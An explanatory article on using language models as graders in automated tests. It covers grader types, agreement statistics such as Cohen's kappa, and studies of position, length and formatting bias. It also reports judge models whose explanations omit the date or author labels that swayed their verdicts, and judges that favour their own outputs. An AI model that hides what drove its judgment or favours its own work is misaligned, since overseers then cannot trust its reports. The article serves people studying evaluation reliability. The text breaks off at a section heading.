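# Language models as graders in automated tests, and the difficulty of relying on them less

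## Why automated tests use one model to grade another

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers test it much as they test other software, using a test suite, which is a set of inputs that a program runs automatically, together with a rule for scoring each output. They rerun the suite whenever they change the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on, and treat a drop in the score as a warning that something has broken. The grader is whatever turns an output into a score. For multiple-choice questions, it can be a line of code that compares the output with an answer key. But a helpful reply or a good summary can take thousands of forms, too many to list in a key. Developers therefore often use a second language model, the judge, to grade the output of the first (the evaluated model). This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

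### One test case, from input to score

Customer service was the most common use of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) in LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 professionals. Suppose a shop uses a support bot and gives customers 30 days from delivery to return an item. A developer writes one test case with the question "How long do I have to return a jacket?" and the requirement that a correct reply give the 30-day limit. The test program sends the bot the question with the same instructions and documents that would accompany a real customer's question. It then saves the reply and sends it to the grader, which returns pass or fail. After the last case, the program reports the share that passed, and the developer compares it with last week's.

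The simplest grader is a search for the string "30 days". It passes "You have 30 days from delivery" but fails "You've got a 30-day window" and "Send it back within thirty days of its arrival", which are also correct. It also passes "We used to allow 30 days, but now you have 60", which is wrong. The developer can add "thirty" and "30-day" to the search, but each addition is a guess about how the bot might word a future answer.

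Now suppose the bot replies, "Good news! You have a full 60 days from delivery to send your jacket back." The string search happens to catch this error. A judge that receives only the question and the reply may well miss it, because the reply is polite, clear and on topic, and a 60-day window is plausible. The judge needs the policy text as well. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a check against the policy in its sample test for a refund agent. One line of the rubric (the written criteria that the judge applies) requires the reply to be based on what the agent's policy lookup returned.

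### Where a verdict gets its authority

The policy text is the test oracle here, the authority used to decide whether an output is right. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable one. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, checking that result requires knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. The leap-year rule is public and short, but many systems have no such rule. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) gives the classic statement of the problem, which is that the only way to check an output is to do the same work again.

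Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies that use language models to help test ordinary software. They distinguish how a test computes its verdict from what could be cited to defend that verdict, which researchers often conflate. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" describes only how the verdict is computed. If the judge is given a shop's return policy, its verdict is based on a specification. Without the policy, the same judge relies on whatever it learned about return windows in training, but a pass looks the same in the test report either way. Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without any specification. The review's ranking of sources is a conceptual argument about what makes a verdict defensible and does not measure error rates. Even a very good judge would reach wrong verdicts if the policy it was given were out of date.

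A language model can answer the same input correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) therefore distinguishes an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which judges many runs of the same input. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). Repeating every case also multiplies the number of outputs to grade, which gives developers another reason to look for a cheaper grader than a person.

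### Four kinds of grader

People can grade almost anything, and researchers still treat their verdicts as the standard. But human grading is slow and expensive, so it covers few outputs.

Overlap metrics are an older way to grade outputs automatically. BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer known to be correct. If the reference is "You have 30 days from delivery to return the jacket", the wrong reply "You have 60 days from delivery to return the jacket" shares nine of its ten words, while the correct reply "Send it back within thirty days of its arrival" shares only one. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, note that both metrics often correlate weakly with human judgment on complex or creative tasks. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring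 in NLG?*, found that 81.5% of papers on machine translation still used BLEU, which they attribute partly to older datasets that supply only one reference answer per item.

Besides searching for strings, code can run a program that the model wrote or check whether a number is within a tolerance. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses code when correct answers have a standard form or can be checked by running code. When valid answers differ in content and presentation, he adds a model as a judge, gives it a rubric, and keeps human review to calibrate it.

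| Grader | Cost and speed | Coverage | How it can go wrong on the return question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Expensive, slow, often need expertise | Almost any output, in small samples | A reviewer who has not read the policy passes "60 days" |
| Overlap metrics | Very cheap, very fast | Outputs with a reference answer | "60 days" outscores a correct paraphrase |
| Code | Very cheap, very fast, repeatable | Outputs with a fixed form or a runnable check | A string search fails "thirty days" |
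| Judge | Costs more than code and less than people; verdicts can vary between runs | Open-ended outputs, in large numbers | Without the policy text, "60 days" passes |

There is an economic incentive to automate grading even where automation grades less well. In its developer documentation, Anthropic recommends asking many questions with slightly noisier automated grading rather than a few graded by hand, and it ranks code as the fastest and most reliable method. Testers use language models to grade the answers that code can't grade.

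### What goes into a judge prompt and what comes out

A developer can use a general-purpose model as a judge by writing it a prompt, without giving the model special training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompt templates for three grading formats.

In pairwise grading, the prompt contains instructions, the user's question and two answers, A and B. The instructions tell the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie, in double square brackets so that the test program can find and record the letter. If the judge doesn't follow the format, there is no verdict to record, which happened in up to 3.8% of cases in one of the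 study's tests.

In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer, writes an explanation, and then rates the answer from 1 to 10. Many test suites ask for pass or fail instead. Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer to either format and tells the judge to compare against it and to identify and correct mistakes. For the shop, the prompt would contain the customer's question, the policy paragraph, the bot's reply and one criterion: the reply must state the window given in the policy. If the bot answers "60 days", a working judge writes that the policy allows 30 and then "fail". Anthropic advises letting the judge give an answer such as "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate judge for each criterion.

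Pairwise comparison requires more judgments than single-answer grading. Six models make 15 pairs, so a set of 80 questions needs 1,200 comparisons, or 2,400 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Single-answer grading needs 480 judgments. With twenty models, the number of pairs rises to 190. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that single-answer grading may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

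### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Hardly any research papers used models as judges before 2023. Zheng and colleagues started from a mismatch between exam scores and user preferences. Vicuna-13B was a version of Meta's LLaMA-13B with extra training on conversations, and people strongly preferred chat models of this kind to the raw originals. Yet Vicuna scored only about five points higher than LLaMA on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (52.1 against 47.0). When OpenAI's GPT-4 graded their answers to open-ended questions, Vicuna got 6.39 out of ten and LLaMA 2.61.

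To test whether such grades could be trusted, the researchers collected human votes in two ways. The first used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. The second used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two unnamed models and vote for the reply they prefer. It gathered around 30,000 votes in a month, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them.

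On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the experts' votes 85% of the time, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. These figures are the basis for the paper's main finding that GPT-4 agrees with humans over 80% of the time, "the same level of agreement between humans".

The headline figure leaves out ties, and the researchers counted as a tie every case where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts. Guessing would score 33% with ties included and 50% without them. Excluding ties leaves only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for the pairs furthest apart. Developers who compare a bot with its previous week's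 version are usually comparing a close pair.

When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's judgment. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's judgments may have included points the experts had missed, or they may only have been persuasive. The study has no independent answer key to determine which.

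The paper also reported most of the errors that later work has measured. The first was position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both ways in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was deliberately hard, since two answers from one model may not differ in any way that matters, but judges could declare a tie. The researchers also padded 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of each list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. Finally, they looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win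 rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but the researchers considered the data too limited to establish the effect.

GPT-4 sometimes accepts wrong answers to arithmetic questions that it can solve itself. One question gave the prices of ten books, which come to $280. The two answers to be graded, $115 and $295, were both wrong. GPT-4 got $280 when asked separately, but as a judge it wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 makes 295 and declared the second answer correct. Over ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Instructing it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate session and pasting that solution into the prompt as a reference cut it to 3. The reference helped, even though it was GPT-4's own work, because the model had produced it before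 seeing the wrong answers.

The researchers proposed countering position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of comparisons. All three judge models are long obsolete, and researchers have since given their successors harder tests.

### How far the practice has spread

Yang and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four language-technology conferences. People who checked a sample agreed with the extraction on 95% of papers about whether the paper used a model as a judge. Among 3,334 papers on text generation, under 1% used a judge before 2023 and 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period, so judges are now more common. After adjustment for year, task and venue, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely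 as others to report human evaluation too, so judges have not simply replaced people. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge compared its verdicts with human ones.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reviewed 67 papers about methods for estimating when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. Such work needs a verdict on every answer. In 26 of the papers a language model gave the verdicts, and 6 used human labelling. Of the 61 papers that used some automated grader, 14 had validated it against human judgments.

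Companies use judges about as often, but with more human review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed teams with agents in use or in pilot. Of the 31 that answered the question on evaluation methods, 74% used human checking, 52% a judge and 42% rules in code. In the paper's interviews, every team with a judge also used human review, for instance by sending low-confidence cases to experts and spot-checking some of the rest. The sample is small, but LangChain's much larger survey found similar rates, 59.8% for human review and 53.3% for judges. LangChain sells tools for this kind of work, and 63% of its respondents came from the technology industry, so its figures are probably higher than those for business in general.

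*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that developers now also use judges' verdicts beyond testing, as the reward signal when training models and to filter synthetic training data. An error in a judge can therefore affect the next model as well as a test report.

### Three dependences

A team that adopts a judge comes to depend on a model's opinion, on the human labels used to check the judge, and usually on an outside vendor. Reducing one of these dependencies often leaves the others unchanged. The shop could avoid needing a vendor's service by running a freely downloadable judge on its own computers, but it would still rely on a model's opinion. Pasting the return policy into the prompt of a vendor's model leaves less room for opinion, though the shop still depends on the vendor.

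A test depends on a model's opinion when the verdict rests on what the judge learned in training and how it interprets the case. This dependence lets "60 days" through. It is small when the judge only has to compare two numbers and large when it rates empathy.

A team that uses a vendor's model as a judge can lose access to it, or the model can change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve judges on a single hosted platform, sending each the same 12 essays at intervals to check that nothing had changed. Partway through, the provider reclassified one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, as "legacy", and the service refused all 12 requests. The audit has Portuguese scores from that judge but no English ones. A refusal is easy to notice, but a vendor can also alter a model without changing its name, and then the shop's pass rate moves although its bot has not changed. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes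 software that logs versions, settings and data so that others can repeat a judge's evaluation, but it lists hosted closed models among the things that logging cannot make reproducible. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said their prompts and evaluations were tied to the behaviour of particular models, and some kept old models running beside the new ones for that reason.

Developers usually test a judge against human labels, which are people's verdicts treated as correct, so flaws in the labels affect every claim about the judge. The experts in the MT-Bench study disagreed with one another in about a fifth of comparisons, even when ties were excluded. Published accounts also often omit information that readers need to assess the labels. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used human evaluation for long texts and found that only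 around half included the graders' guidelines. At the shop, a labeller who didn't have the policy would probably mark "60 days" as correct, and a judge that made the same mistake would then score as accurate.

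## How reliable model judges are

Developers usually check a judge by having people grade some of the same outputs and measuring how often the judge's verdict matches the human label. This share is called exact-match agreement, and Zheng and colleagues reported 85% for GPT-4. It is simple to compute, but a worthless judge can still score high on it.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose the shop's staff label 200 of the support bot's replies and find 160 correct and 40 wrong. A judge that passes every reply without reading it agrees with the staff 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

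κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its usual rate of passes and fails but assigned them at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything agrees with the staff on 80% of replies, but its chance agreement is also 80%, so its κ is 0.

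When a judge agrees with the staff on 85% of replies, κ still depends on how many replies each of them passes. If both pass half the replies, random verdicts at that rate would both be "pass" on 25% of them and both be "fail" on another 25%. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and κ is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If both pass 80% of replies, random verdicts would both be "pass" on 64% and both be "fail" on 4%. Chance agreement is then 0.68, and κ is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

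The lower figure reflects a real problem. At 85% agreement, the judge misgrades 30 of the 200 replies. Since it passes as many replies as the staff do, it must have failed 15 correct replies and passed 15 wrong ones. The shop built the test to catch wrong replies, and the judge misses 15% of them when there are 100 but 37.5% when there are only 40.

κ has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge. Take a judge that passes 90% of correct replies and fails 90% of wrong ones. Its κ is 0.80 if half the replies are wrong and 0.43 if only 5% are, though the judge is the same. For a pass/fail judge it is more informative to report the two error rates separately, as sensitivity (the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes) and specificity (the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails).

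Two more statistics measure a judge's consistency. Test-retest reliability is how closely its verdicts match when it grades the same items again with nothing changed. The position flip rate is the share of answer pairs on which its verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. Both are easy to measure because they need no human labels, but without labels they can't show whether a verdict is right.

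### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed exact-match agreement and κ for a large group of judges, and test-retest reliability and flip rates for most of them. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026, including the frontier models of that spring. Every judge got the same pairwise prompt. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. To make the judges comparable, they switched off or cut back the step-by-step reasoning many of the models do before answering. Developers who leave reasoning on may get different results.

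The judges evaluated three sets of answer pairs. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences, including ties. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs that test whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. The standard software for RewardBench puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so the right label is always "A" and κ is exactly 0 for every judge, regardless of accuracy. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the order to make κ informative.

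| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench κ | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
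| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The paper's main finding is the gap between exact-match agreement and κ, shown in the first two columns of figures. Across all 21 judges, agreement on MT-Bench runs from 79% to 85% and κ from 0.38 to 0.51, with κ 34 to 41 points lower for each judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that exact-match agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad.

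### Ties explain about half of the gap

The arithmetic behind this conclusion is wrong. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or tie). They write that agreement of 80–85% then corresponds to a κ near 0.48. But 85% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a κ of 0.78. At 85% agreement, κ would be 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 71%.

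Ties likely explain much of the gap between exact-match agreement and κ. Norman and colleagues follow Zheng and colleagues in leaving ties out of exact-match agreement, but they do not say they left them out of κ. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4's agreement with the experts fell from 85% to 66% when ties were included. Agreement of 66% with a chance level of one third gives a κ of 0.49, close to what the strongest judges get in the 2026 tables. If κ includes ties, about 19 points of the gap come from including them and about 17 from correcting for chance.

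Claude Sonnet 4 has higher agreement on MT-Bench than GPT-4o (84.3% against 83.2%) but a lower κ (0.440 against 0.451), which is another sign that the tables' two columns cover different items. This would be unusual if both calculations used the same items and labels, but it could easily happen if only κ counted ties and Claude Sonnet 4 handled them worse.

A fair comparison of raw agreement with κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, uses the same items for both. κ is then around 15 to 17 points lower. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested ways of reducing bias in five judge models, and the best configuration reached 71.0% agreement with a κ of 0.549, a gap of 16 points.

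Norman and colleagues also found that the average gap shrinks from 39 points on MT-Bench to 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. They attribute this to a shift from balanced three-way labels to unbalanced two-way labels, but at a given level of agreement that shift would widen the gap, because chance agreement is lowest when there are many labels in equal proportions. A simpler explanation is that every RewardBench pair has a winner and judges match the labels more often there, which leaves less for the correction to remove. Their advice to report κ is still good, but the gap varies too much to justify subtracting 35 points from every published agreement figure.

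The model judges of 2026, with a κ of about 0.45 on MT-Bench, roughly match the level of agreement among human experts. The experts in the 2023 study agreed with one another 63% of the time with ties included, which is a κ of about 0.44 at the same chance level.

### Rankings change with the benchmark

MT-Bench also no longer shows progress between models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same κ there (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), while on JudgeBench they rise from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. The scores of all the judges tested span 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench.

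Judges therefore rank differently on the two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B drops 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14, and one figure caption puts Llama 19th, but the κ values in the tables make it 20th.) Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Part of this reordering is noise, because only about three points of κ separate the 5th judge on MT-Bench from the 16th, and a slightly different sample could reorder them. But Llama's κ falls to 0.28 on JudgeBench, which is much too large a drop to be noise. Llama picks the answers people like about as often as the best judges do, but it is poor at picking the correct one.

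For the shop, a judge's ability to recognise a correct answer matters more, since "60 days" is a likeable but wrong reply. A developer who chose a judge by its MT-Bench score could end up with one that rarely catches the error. A chatbot's general reputation is no better a guide. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that a high Elo rating, the score a model earns by winning head-to-head contests, does not predict how well it rejects wrong answers. Price is a poor guide too. Kimi K2.5 cost about an eighth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices and ranked fourth on JudgeBench, with a κ of 0.72.

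### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. Both answers in each pair were good, so the choice was meant to be hard. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict. About a third of the questions got the same verdict all 50 times, but for 28% of them, more than a fifth of verdicts differed from the most common one. On one reasoning question the share reached 56%, which could exceed half because the judge could also declare a tie.

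The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so the 13.6% includes the effects of both position and chance variation in the model's output. Yagubyan ran these trials at the default temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though verdicts on one question still split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers, where rounding and the grouping of requests can slightly alter a calculation.

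Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote makes the result more consistent. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and reaching 95% took eleven. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching even 90% took fifteen. A suite of 80 cases with eleven votes each needs 880 calls to the judge. The extra calls give a better estimate of the answer this judge tends to give, but if that answer is wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single verdict.

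The wording of the prompt can affect verdicts as much as chance does. Yagubyan reworded the judge prompt without changing its meaning and tested both versions on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Given the same prompt, the two judges agreed on 22 of 29 questions (κ = 0.51). Scores on a ten-point scale were no steadier. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, while the average difference between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. These results come from 29 questions and two older models from one company, so the percentages will not carry over to other judges.

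Test results can vary more from day to day than within one session. The data company Scale uses models as judges to compare pairs of AI agents that differ in one respect. According to Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance*, results of the same test moved by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. A developer can tell such a shift from a real change in the bot by saving last week's replies and regrading them alongside this week's.

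### Repeatable and biased

A judge's verdicts can also be highly repeatable and still unfair. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of a possible 1, and also the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination in a milder form. Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, but the two are compatible, since a program that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

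Position bias here is the distance between one half and the share of wins that went to the first answer when each pair was shown in both orders. Zero means that neither position had an advantage. The 21 judges ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, and the three current Anthropic models averaged 0.020. Position bias differs from the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which a judge changes its verdict after a swap. Kimi K2.5 changed its verdict on 9.5% of pairs, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so its position bias was only 0.004. Its scores would be fair to both positions on average but unreliable on single cases.

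The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile for Qwen, the worst judge. If it changes its verdict on 18.9% of pairs, it should favour one position by at most half of that, or 0.095, unless it also declares a great many ties. The paper reports 0.192. The paper probably ranks the judges correctly, but the true bias may be about half of what it reports.

Flip rates are usually higher on harder material. The average rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and the rates of ten of the 17 judges rose by at least half. (The figure in the paper's text is seven, which doesn't match its table.) Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had lower flip rates on JudgeBench. Position bias has clearly declined since 2023, when the best judge in Zheng and colleagues' test changed its verdict on 35% of pairs, though those pairs were unusually close. Soumik found position effects of at most 0.04. Yagubyan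 reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, but it had written that answer every time, so self-preference could explain some of the effect.

### Length, formatting and long lists of rules

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 padding test, two of the three judges had nearly always preferred the longer answer. Norman and colleagues suggest that validation no longer needs to prioritize length bias, at least with ordinary pairwise prompts.

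That is too optimistic, because the two studies measured different things. Zheng and colleagues lengthened answers without adding anything to them, while the other study used a correlation across ordinary answer pairs, which differ in more than length. Soumik's test is closer to the 2023 one because it pairs answers with expanded versions of them. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred the longer version, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was about neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash was unbiased in the correlation study but clearly biased in Soumik's. Developers can test whether a judge rewards padding by padding some answers and checking whether it prefers them.

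Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik gave the judges the same kind of content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points. Bias scores ran from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of Markdown. If someone changes the shop's bot to answer in bullet points, it may score higher against last week's version even though its answers are no better. Soumik also found that combining several countermeasures raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the labels by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

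An attractive layout can also raise an answer's scores on criteria that have nothing to do with layout. Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges calls this a halo effect, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) gives evidence of something similar in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that relies on model judges. The judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria had correlations above 0.93. Good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, but with correlations that high, each score adds hardly any information to the others. For one judge, the criterion scores left more than 90% of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained.

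Google's remedy is a separate judge call for each criterion, which Anthropic also advises. Newer evidence from rule-checking supports this. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether a reply broke a given rule, first on its own and then within a longer list. In their example, a parent asks about melatonin for a 10-year-old, and the reply calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked all of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, which include that rule.

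The inconsistency nearly always made the judge more lenient, and it grew with the length of the list for every model tested. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. A developer who pastes a twenty-page policy into one judge prompt, instead of splitting it across twenty calls, may therefore get a higher pass rate for that reason alone.

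### Causes that the explanations leave out

Developers read a judge's explanations to check whether it is working properly. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations mention what influenced the verdict. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave each text an invented label, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025. Then they swapped the labels without changing the texts, so any systematic change in the verdicts had to come from the labels. They also counted how often the explanations mentioned the labels.

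The date labels had a strong effect. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 30 percentage points more often when that answer carried the newer date. The difference was 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but their verdicts still shifted by over 30 points. On creative writing, these two judges mentioned the dates rarely or never. Labels for who had written an answer had less effect. Judges preferred answers labelled "expert", followed by "human", "language model" and "unknown", and almost never mentioned the label in their explanations.

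Some of this influence is defensible. An answer to a scientific question from 1950 may well be out of date, and a sensible person could take that into account, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a short story. Someone who read only the judges' explanations would have missed the influence in nearly every case. The six judges are from older generations, and newer ones may behave differently, but the remedy is easy enough to adopt without waiting to find out. If the shop asks a judge to compare "current version" with "new version", it should remove those names from the prompt, along with dates and anything else about where the replies came from.

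*The Stability Trap* (2026) describes another way explanations can mislead. Some judges give the same pass or fail on every run but support it with different reasons. A judge can do this and still get a high test-retest score, because the score covers only verdicts. This is a problem when a developer uses the reasons to decide what to fix in the bot.

### When people disagree about the right label

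In all the agreement figures above, the human label counts as correct. Yagubyan cites earlier work in which human graders reached a κ of only 0.3 to 0.6 with one another on subjective language tasks. Disagreement this large affects how a judge's score can be interpreted.

When experts disagree with each other, "as good as a human" is an easier standard for a model judge to meet than it sounds. If nine out of ten experts would prefer the same answer in every comparison, two experts chosen at random agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random expert 90% of the time. The MT-Bench figures, 81% agreement among the experts and 85% between GPT-4 and the experts, fit this pattern. GPT-4 could score above the experts just by siding with the majority more often than a single expert does, and on these assumptions it still fell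 short of the 90% that always doing so would achieve.

How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If a labeller who didn't have the policy passed "60 days", the label is a mistake and the developer should fix it. But if the rubric asks for a friendly reply, one labeller may find an exclamation mark friendly and another pushy, and neither has misread anything. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with items of the second kind, where the instructions allow more than one rating.

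Forcing a single label onto items that have more than one reasonable verdict can give the worse judge a higher score. Suppose that 70 of 100 replies have one clear verdict and 30 could reasonably go either way. One judge gets all 70 clear cases right and matches the labeller's choice on half of the other 30 by chance, for 85% agreement. A second judge gets 5 of the clear cases wrong but tends to favour the same verdicts as the labeller and matches 22 of the 30 open ones, for 87%. The second judge scores higher even though it is the only one that got any clear cases wrong. To avoid this, a developer can collect several labels for each item and report agreement separately for the items on which the labellers were unanimous, or let labellers mark every verdict they would accept. Either approach takes more labelling time.

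### What a sound validation includes

Norman and colleagues end with a minimum protocol. They recommend that developers report κ next to any agreement figure and treat κ as the main number, measure position bias by running each pair in both orders, and repeat the whole test at least three times at a temperature of zero. The repeats must not use stored responses, which would make the judge appear perfectly consistent. Under the protocol, developers also use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they should confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

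Google's guidance overlaps with this. As Lagonsin describes it, teams should have the judge score the same outputs several times and treat large swings as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. They should compare the judge with expert human decisions, using a statistic that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most items in the test set are valid. They should also run at least two different models on the same output, since a growing difference between them is a warning that one has deteriorated.

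On human labels, Google's version is the more useful of the two. Public benchmarks help a developer rule out weak judges, but nothing in MT-Bench or JudgeBench resembles a question about returning a jacket, and a judge whose rank moves by 15 places between two benchmarks may move again on a third. The shop needs labels on its own bot's replies, including enough wrong ones, from people who have the policy in front of them. If staff label 100 replies and the judge agrees on 85, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. If 20 of the 100 are wrong and the judge catches 12, its specificity is 60%, with a margin of more than 20 points. The developer can narrow that second margin by writing extra wrong replies, though invented errors may be easier to spot than the bot's own.

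Neither published set of recommendations includes a test for formatting, which had the largest effect in Soumik's study. A developer can add one in an afternoon by taking replies whose grades are already known, rewriting them with bullet points or padding while keeping the facts the same, and running the judge again. Any verdict that changes is an error, so the developer can find errors without labeling anything new. The same method works for a pass/fail judge, which has no second answer to swap.

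## Self-preference and errors that models share

A judge that often picks its own answer may be right to do so, because that answer may be better. But the judge may also overrate text because it wrote it, which is self-preference in the strict sense. Or it may overrate text from models by the same developer or built on the same base, which is family preference.

A win rate alone doesn't show whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are better or because it is biased. A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons is biased if that answer is better in only half of them, but not if it is better in 70%. Researchers have therefore tried to hold quality constant, and the amount of self-preference they find depends heavily on how they do it.

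### Comparing answers of equal quality

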